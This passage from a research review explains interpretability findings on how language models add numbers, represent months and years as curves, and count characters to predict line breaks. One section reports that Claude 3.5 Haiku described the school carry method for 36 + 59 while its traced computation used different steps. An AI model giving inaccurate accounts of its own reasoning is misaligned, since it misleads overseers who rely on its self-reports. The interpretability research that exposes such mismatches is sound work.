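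Studies of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, found a similar schedule. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little information the model needs to move between positions. For roughly the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many prompts containing the same token and different numbers elsewhere. This removed any information a position held about the other numbers. They then let the last position read from the others for only two layers, and the remaining layers used only the information already at that position. The model kept 99.5% of its correct answers on sums of three numbers and 85.4% on sums of two. It evidently doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position before adding the third.

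In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the answer from the same model's activations. The probes succeeded only at the last token position, from about layer 16 onwards, just after information about the two numbers reaches that position.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to find the layers at which different kinds of information become readable in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The form of the expression (for example, whether the larger number came first) was readable by about layer 14. Carries and sums were readable with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19, but the separate digits of the sum were readable only after about layer 28. When Yan converted each layer's activation directly into a prediction, the correct answer first ranked highest somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

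Yan interprets this to mean that the model first calculates the sum and then works out its digits. But the probes for sums only had to distinguish numbers within a block such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. They also had 400 examples of each sum, while the probes for digits had 1,000 problems altogether. The gap between layers 19 and 28 may therefore come partly from these differences between the probes. As Yan acknowledges, the study also can't show that the model uses the information the probes detect.

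### Rotation or a collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues disagree that language models add with a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on the four basic arithmetic operations, measuring how much each neuron affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots had simple patterns. For example, one neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to remainders, to patterns of digits or to two equal numbers. The researchers call these neurons heuristics and the whole collection a bag of heuristics, because no neuron finds the answer by itself.

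In a simplified example, three such neurons solve 36 + 59. One adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99, another to multiples of 5, and a third to odd numbers. The correct answer, 95, gets three points, while the next-highest answers, such as 85, 90 and 97, get two. The real neurons are far more numerous and their patterns are less regular, but they combine in the same way.

A program that compared each neuron's activity with a list of such rules found a match for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers tested the matches by switching off all the neurons with a given rule. Accuracy fell more on problems to which the rule applied than on others, by 29% on average from a starting level of 95%. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off as many neurons for rules that didn't apply.

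These heuristic neurons are compatible with the helix because a neuron can produce its pattern by applying a threshold to a wave. The wave cos(2π*s*/5) is 1 when the sum *s* is a multiple of 5, 0.31 when it is one away and −0.81 when it is two away, so a ReLU neuron that receives this wave minus 0.5 is active only for multiples of 5. A neuron that receives cos(2π(*s* − 95)/100) minus 0.9 is active for sums from 88 to 102, and again for sums a hundred higher unless the helix's linear component keeps it inactive. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with waves of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* at the four periods, along with linear terms. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance.

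The two teams also traced mistakes to similar causes. Nikankin and colleagues found that when the model got a problem wrong, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. They had expected these problems to have too few matching neurons, but they had slightly more than the problems the model got right. In GPT-J, too, the mistakes seem to arise when the model converts its code for the sum into scores.

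Researchers still dispute how the model gets from the codes of 36 and 59 to the code of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate this step. They suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but the Pizza algorithm or many memorised cases could also produce a code of the sum. The dispute over permutations showed that outputs can match a formula even when no component calculates it. The evidence that GPT-J has a circular code for the sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces this code by rotation. The helix for *a* + *b* fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because it has a different type of MLP.

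In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues tracked the heuristic neurons from training step 23,000, when the model first added well, to step 143,000. The final set of neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their rules to the end provided an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' contribution to performance. The researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced, and no sudden change like the one in grokking.

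### The same neurons in code and word problems

A collection of rules might depend on how a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three.

In Llama 3 8B, the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. From layer 16 onwards, the researchers kept only the shared neurons among the top 100 to 500 in each layer and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. This was enough to restore almost full performance on addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed it. Random sets of neurons of the same size had much less effect in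 both tests.

The team also took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

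Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which fails when its neurons are in the wrong state. The claim that the formats share a circuit is well supported. The transfer is weaker evidence about why the original run failed, because the copied activations came from a run that had already found the right answer. The model could have gone wrong earlier, when it read the problem or moved the numbers to the last position. Naganna and colleagues note that the sparse route found by Mamidanna and colleagues doesn't work for word problems and code.

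The neurons' rules varied more across formats than their importance did. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons fell into the same rule categories in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much more common. A neuron can have several labels, and in the strictest comparison the labels had an average overlap of 75% for addition. So a label such as "answers between 90 and 99" only approximately describes what a neuron does.

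### A rough size and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They used an attribution graph built from a sparse dictionary with 30 million features. To interpret a feature, they plotted its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends on the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, while one that depends on the last digits of both numbers produces a regular grid of dots.

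The graph for 36 + 59 contains two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that particular combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

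The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next closest, 85 and 105, are 7 and 13 away from 92, so the estimate can be several units off without causing a mistake.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It is also active in many other contexts that call for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In a list of academic references, it was active before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude also uses similar features for intermediate steps, such as adding 4 + 5 when computing (4 + 5) × 3.

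Claude's two paths resemble parts of the other accounts. The line and the large circle carry information about rough size, and the three small circles together determine the last digit. Among the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues found for addition, the most common labels concerned the answer's digits, remainder or range. The resemblance is weaker for the middle step, where Claude appears to look up 6 + 9, while the Clock would rotate one angle by the other. A test could distinguish the two by moving an input smoothly from the code for 6 to the code for 7, as Fuentes and colleagues did in a small network. The result should also move smoothly under rotation, but change more abruptly if the network uses a table of separate entries.

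### Digits, and the problem of the carry

In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues argue that language models calculate each digit of the answer separately. They searched for neurons whose activity depended on the pair of digits in one position. In 347 + 231, for example, these pairs are 7 and 1, 4 and 3, and 3 and 2. They then swapped the activations of one group of neurons between two problems.

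If the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 receive their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The separation between digits is also imperfect, since swapping the units in the 8B model added about 11 percentage points to the probability of an answer with both the units and the tens replaced.

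These groups are much larger than the bag of heuristics. In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of the three groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. This is at least partly because Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons that distinguish between digit pairs, which a neuron can do without having much effect on the answer. They examined some of the highest-scoring neurons and found familiar rules in the expected groups. A neuron for even answers belonged to the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Based on a small number of examples, they suggest that heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits.

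This account does not explain how the model handles carries. For 36 + 59, the units circuit gets 5 from 6 and 9, and the tens circuit gets 8 from 3 and 5, which gives 85 instead of 95. The main experiments avoided this problem by using only sums without carries.

In a further test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues took a problem without a carry, again like 347 + 231 = 578, and swapped in units from a problem with one, like 347 + 415 = 762. The answer should become 582 if the units circuit also produced the carry, and 572 if it did not. Answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model probably handles carries outside the units circuit.

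This result also bears on the rough-size account, though less clearly. If the estimate is 578 and the new last digit is 2, the nearest candidate is 582, which is four away, while keeping the tens digit gives 572, which is six away. If Llama consistently favored 572 in such cases, that would count against it having a path like Claude's. But if the new last digit were 4, choosing the nearest candidate and keeping the tens digit would both give 574. The published results average over 200 pairs of problems, so they can't separate the two accounts, but a test using only pairs where the predictions differ could.

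Other evidence about carries is mixed. Yan's probes decoded them almost perfectly by layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama, but the model may not use that information. If GPT-J sometimes lost a carry, answering 85 instead of 95 for example, then answers that are ten too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference of this kind. This fits a model that adds on circles without carrying, and doesn't support digit circuits in GPT-J. The Llama models may well work differently.

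### The method Claude described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got the answer. Claude described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The attribution graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum, including the estimate of the total. Claude does seem to use a memorised result for 6 + 9, as it said. But it also described carrying the one and adding the tens digits separately, steps that are not in the researchers' account of the graph, and it left out the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to calculate through training that did not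 require its method to match an explanation.

However, the graph may omit a carry step. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small part of the model's mechanisms. Their swap from 6 + 9 to 9 + 9 doesn't rule out carrying, because both sums produce a carry and the school method would also give 1998. A better test would replace the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 4, because both sums end in 5 but only 6 + 9 produces a carry. If Claude carried the 1 as it described, its answer to 36 + 59 should drop to 85, whereas the two paths in the graph would still lead to 95.

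## Why numbers, months and years form circles and curves in language models

GPT-J already represents numbers with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 after its first layer, before it has done any addition. Many language models also place the months in order around a circle and historical years along a curve. The addition table can explain such shapes in a network trained only on modular addition. But a language model learns from ordinary text, so researchers have looked for the cause in the statistics of text.

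### Counting which months occur together

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with simple word embeddings like those of word2vec. This 2013 method gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words occur near each other. The team took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. If *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of two words and *P*ᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair, the table they used has the entries

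$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry in the table is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Training word2vec roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. When the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table, they capture its strongest patterns, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table.

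For two months, the entry depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so the entry for January and February is about the same as the one for November and December. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping to the front. Such a table is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are sines and cosines because, as in modular addition, shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency.

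The measured values fall roughly exponentially with distance. Suppose each extra month multiplies the value by 0.6, counting both ways round the year:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the table | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A cosine wave over the year is 1 in January, 0 in April, −1 in July and 0 in October. Multiplying it by January's row and adding up the products gives about 2. April's row gives 0, because the months before and after April cancel, and July's gives about −2. The table therefore roughly doubles the wave and keeps its shape. It does the same to the matching sine wave, so these two are tied as the patterns the table amplifies most. Using them as coordinates puts the months on a circle.

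There are weaker waves too. If *q* is the factor by which the value falls per month, the wave that completes *n* cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(30^\circ n)+q^2}}.$$

With *q* = 0.6, the second wave has 65% of the first one's amplitude and the third has 49%. The second wave rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The word embeddings matched these predictions well, except for "May", which is also a verb and which the researchers left out when they calculated the main directions. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, produced a similar circle. When its prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for full language models is the agreement between predicted and measured shapes.

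### Why years form an open curve

Years that are close together also occur together more often, but they don't wrap round. If the set runs from 1700 to 2020, the year 1700 has neighbours on only one side, so the table is no longer circulant and the waves don't complete whole cycles.

Let *x* run from −1 in 1700 to 1 in 2020, and let the entry for two years fall off as exp(−|Δ*x*|/σ), where Δ*x* is the distance between them. For a very large number of evenly spaced points, the eigenvectors are still waves, with amplitudes

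$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

The two ends determine which frequencies *k*ₙ are possible. For the first, third and every other odd-numbered wave, the condition is tan *k* = −σ*k*. With σ = 1, the first three waves are:

| Wave | Cycles from 1700 to 2020 | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.28 |

The first wave has opposite values in 1700 and 2020, so the ends of the curve stay apart. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they form an arch, and the faster waves add ripples to it. (Having a limited number of dimensions can also cause ripples, as with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.) A weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can read the year from the embedding.

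The real curves have kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about those years. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and its representations of years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another more than the theory predicts. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes.

### A circle without pairs of months

If the circle came only from months occurring near other months, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the table. They set every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words, and left the other entries unchanged.

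Embeddings with 25,000 dimensions could have reproduced those zeros, but with 1,000 dimensions, all the months except May still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between them came close to the values the researchers had erased.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the team's model, a hidden variable *t*, the time of year, affects how often each word *i* appears:

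$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)].$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the word's season, and *g* is a bump that is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Averaged over all seasons, two words occur together at a rate that depends only on the gap between their seasons. The rates for all the seasonal words therefore form one large circulant table, and the months are a small part of it. The table's leading waves grow stronger with more seasonal words, while the erased block stays at 12 × 12, so with enough seasonal words, erasing the block hardly changes those waves.

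Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings matched those of the months, so some success was to be expected. Randomly chosen words also helped, but it took many more of them.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same circle in a different kind of network. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage. When the compressed code was short, the autoencoder gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle in this short code. With longer codes, each month got its own direction and the circle disappeared.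 Researchers who study superposition usually treat such overlap as interference that the network has to filter out, but here it was useful.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish this from the circles in modular addition, where the training examples contain no correlations between numbers and the network forms a circle because its calculation uses sines and cosines. A circle in a plot could therefore come from correlations in the training data or from the network's calculation.

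### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory from the symmetry that produces circles to other symmetries. If a group of transformations rearranges a set of words without changing how often any two occur together, the embeddings consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations, the matrices that also appear in networks trained to combine permutations. For the months, the transformations are shifts around the year, and the matrices reduce to sine and cosine waves.

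This symmetry is only approximate in real text. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the distance between two months explained 87% of the variation in their table. If the symmetry were exact, the sine and cosine of each frequency would have equal strength, but the measured strengths were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second.

Storan and colleagues add an example from music. They treated the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words and studied the 24 major and minor triads. The transformations are transposition, which moves a chord up or down, and inversion, which turns it upside down and swaps major with minor. Symmetry under these transformations explained 82% of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

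The strongest wave completes five cycles in the twelve semitones of an octave, so each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, forming the circle of fifths that music students learn. Any table with this symmetry must produce this family of shapes, so finding the same circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is more informative.

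The third example is the night sky. Other researchers had found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. If how often two stars occur together depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. The first three are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next five vary faster across it. Five of seven language models showed the harmonics in the predicted order.

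The team looked for the same pattern in 24 astronomy books and found it, more weakly, in four stargazing guides. They had selected those four because stars close together in the sky also tended to be close together in the text, so the guides show that such text exists but not how common it is. The researchers acknowledge that most families of words probably have no such symmetry.

### Spikes that appear everywhere

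The waves in number embeddings are even more widespread. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took Fourier transforms of the embeddings of whole numbers and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent language models such as Mamba, and in older word vectors. The same spikes appeared when they transformed the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often, so the counts jump at every tenth number.

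A network could learn that 50 is more common than 51 without learning anything about digits. To find out which models had learned more, Fu and colleagues trained several designs on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, in which each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. They then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding and tested them on numbers left out of the probe's training. Their score, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement above chance:

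$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

where *T* is the number of classes. With ten digits, guessing gives 0 and an accuracy of 86.5% gives a score of 85%.

The transformer scored 85% and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 78%. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, stayed at chance, although its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

### How a spike can be unreadable

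Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing an example. They write each number as *n* = *r* + *mT*. When *T* is 10, *r* is the last digit and *m* is the rest, so 437 has *r* = 7 and *m* = 43. Each number gets an embedding with a single entry:

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

Suppose *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.01. Then 437 becomes 7.43, and every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.99. Nine cuts along the line therefore divide all thousand numbers into groups by last digit.

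If *B* is 10 instead, the embedding is the number itself. The numbers ending in 7 are spread over the whole line, at 7, 17, 27 and so on. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one for each last digit, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

The total Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases. It depends only on how much the average embedding differs between last digits, and changing *B* moves all ten averages by the same amount. The transform pools all the numbers, so it can detect a small difference in averages however widely the individual numbers scatter, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately.

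In the second case, the power has no visible spike because a steadily rising line has similar power at neighbouring frequencies. Fu and colleagues also plot an intermediate example (*A* = 5, *B* = 31) in which a peak remains although the digits overlap. The LSTM is a natural example, since its best ratio of variation between digits to variation within them was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's.

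The other half of the theorem is that a probe needs the embedding to have some power at these frequencies. Without it, all ten averages are equal, and the best logistic regression, the kind of probe the team trained, gives the embedding no weight. The paper extends this to every linear classifier, which is slightly too strong. If 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but splitting the values at zero still classifies four of the six numbers correctly as even or odd.

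### What makes the last digit readable

To find out which information in the text matters, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the data.

| Change to the training data | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45% |
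| Context of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped with those of other passages | 29% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The spikes remained after every change, including the last one, so they require only the frequencies of the numbers. The readable code depends on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby, and a long enough context. This is broadly similar to Karkada and colleagues' account of months, where the pattern also comes from many words at once.

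The unaltered transformer scored 96% for whether a number is odd but only 64% for its remainder after division by 5, even though the last digit determines both. One possible reason is that each remainder corresponds to two last digits, such as 2 and 7, which may lie in different parts of the space.

The design of the network and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) also made a difference. The team compared AdamW with Muon, a newer method:

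| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% | 72% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 70% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 80% |
| LSTM | not tested | near chance |

The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with the transformer's 72%, and the gap is still very large. Using 4 layers instead of 12 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39%. Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29%.

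Large published models do much better. In eight of them, with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, probes read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In DeepSeek-V3, the largest, probes could also read remainders for 7 and 9, neither of which is a factor of 10.

The readable code may also help models learn arithmetic. When the team trained two of their models further on addition, the one first trained on unaltered data learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But random numbers also remove everything else a model could learn about quantities, so the readable code may not be the cause of the faster learning.

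### Learning from sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. In sums with up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 200,700, the model has to add 456 and 700, output 156 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. With both optimizers, the models developed clear spikes and nearly perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

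When all the numbers and their sums were below 1,000, each fitted into one token, so no sum wrapped around after 999. The Fourier spikes then varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. Of the two runs with AdamW, one learned to add unseen pairs and the other never did. The tokenizer seems to be responsible, because on six-digit sums a model with three-digit tokens learned the usual periodic representation, while one with six-digit tokens didn't.

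The number base also mattered. In base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15, while in base 16 the model learned none. The team points out that 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5 split into factors with no common divisor above 1, so the model can break the problem into smaller independent ones, while 16 can't be split this way. That fits the results. Base-16 sums also wrap round, and their last digit still determines whether they are odd, so wrapping alone evidently isn't enough to produce readable remainders. Training in base 9, which can't be split, and base 12, which can, would test the explanation further.

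### From a readable code to one the model uses

A Fourier spike by itself therefore doesn't show that a model has a usable encoding. Fu and colleagues direct this criticism partly at Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. But Nanda and colleagues also removed individual frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched their helix into GPT-J, so neither team's conclusion depends on spikes alone.

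A model may have a readable code but not use it in a particular calculation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months, on which half a turn from August leads to February, but does not use it to answer "What month is six months after August?" The model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same number code as in ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February.

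The evidence comes from patching the part of the activations that holds the sum, around layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied this part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, patching in this direction produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

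Probes at the position where the model produces its answer found no reliable circle of months until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also does not establish how the model turns 14 into February, which may well involve the circle.

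## Counting characters to break a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but doesn't use the circle to add months. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to count characters, and researchers have traced how it uses the curve almost all the way to the output.

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the newline, the token that ends a line, in such text, Claude 3.5 Haiku needs to count the characters in the line so far. But its input is a list of token numbers, and the number for "called" doesn't show that the word has six letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model counts characters despite this.

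The main example is a short passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46. Claude therefore has to work out the next word, its length, the length of the line so far and the limit.

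The passage doesn't state the line-length limit. Its first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit could be from 49 to 52. With a limit of 51 or 52, "aluminum" would just fit. Claude gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

For systematic tests, the team removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude usually predicted the newlines in the right places. An attribution graph for the aluminum passage suggested three stages:

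1. Early attention heads count the characters in the current line. At each newline, they also count the width of the line that has just ended.
2. Other heads compare the count with the width to estimate how many characters are left.
3. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the next word.

The researchers had first tried probing and patching without the graph and made little progress. They were probing for the wrong quantities, and they hadn't expected Claude to store the line width only at the newline tokens.

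### Turning an average into a count

An attention head averages values from earlier positions, which seems a poor way to count characters because the tokens in a line can average four characters after three tokens or after thirty. Gurnee and colleagues explain the solution with a simplified head that attends to the last newline by default.

Suppose the head gives each token since the newline a share of 0.1 and leaves the rest of its attention on the newline. The newline contributes nothing, and each token contributes its length. After "fathers brought forth", whose tokens have 7, 8 and 6 characters with their spaces, the newline's share is 0.7 and the head's output is

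$$0.1\times7+0.1\times8+0.1\times6=2.1,$$

which is one tenth of the character count. The newline's shrinking share turns the average into a sum. After ten tokens, though, the head has no attention left on the newline and can't count any further.

Claude's heads are cruder, and each covers a different part of the line. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the newline. The line is still short at that point, so the head's output favours counts of 5 to 20 and opposes counts of 30 to 80. Later, the head spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must have about eight tokens. At about five characters per token, that gives the head's default estimate of 40 characters. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are shorter than four characters and raises it if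 they have five or more.

This head therefore estimates the number of tokens, multiplies it by a typical length, and corrects the result for the actual lengths. It can make this correction because Claude's embeddings already contain each token's length, with the lengths arranged roughly in a circle. Other heads keep attending to the newline for longer or shorter stretches.

Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an *R*² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, which refine the first layer's estimate, brings the total to 11 heads and the *R*² to 0.97. The team deliberately left out the MLPs because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much, so the account of this stage is incomplete.

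### A curve with ripples

A linear probe reads the character count from the residual stream after the second layer with an *R*² of 0.985. Such a probe can also read a quantity from a curve, as it can with historical years, so this result doesn't show that Claude stores the count along a straight line.

The sparse dictionary gave the first hint of a curve. Ten of its features respond to different ranges of the character count, which overlap and widen as the count increases. At the word "called", two of them were active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this arrangement tiling, where the joint activity of overlapping features indicates the position along a curve. InceptionV1's curve detectors divide up orientations in a similar way.

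Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular place. On a narrow track, different place cells fire along different stretches. The features' ranges widen as the character count grows, much as brains represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. These similarities are in how the cells and features respond, and they don't show that brains and language models compute the responses in the same way.

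To see the curve, the team averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The averages form a twisted, helix-like curve in the first three components and a curve with a more complicated twist in the next three. Reconstructing the activations from only the ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

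The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each of the 150 counts. A straight line would need only one dimension, but it would have to be very long to keep the counts distinguishable despite noise. The transformer also rescales its activations before each layer, which would squeeze the far end of such a line together. Separate directions would make the counts easy to tell apart, but they would take up many dimensions, and neighbouring counts would be no more alike than distant ones.

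This compromise has a side effect that the team calls ringing. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the gap between counts grows, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again.

A simplified version shows why. Imagine 150 vectors arranged in a closed loop, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. In 150 dimensions this is easy. As with the months, the pattern is a sum of waves around the loop, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves and drops the rest. Five dimensions have room for a constant and two waves. If all of these have equal strength, the similarity of two vectors an angle δ apart is

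$$\frac{1+2\cos\delta+2\cos2\delta}{5}.$$

| Counts apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The fast waves that the approximation drops would have cancelled the dip at 45 and the bump at 75. Without them, the curve ripples.

The researchers got the same pattern from a physical simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract its nearest neighbours along the loop and repel all the others. In three dimensions, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball.

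Both models assume that neighbouring counts should be similar and distant counts should not. They show that ripples are the best way to meet that goal in a small space, but not that Claude's training optimised for it. Real lines also have a beginning and an end, unlike a loop, but the approximation is still good. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variation in Claude's curve than the same number of principal components, which are optimal.

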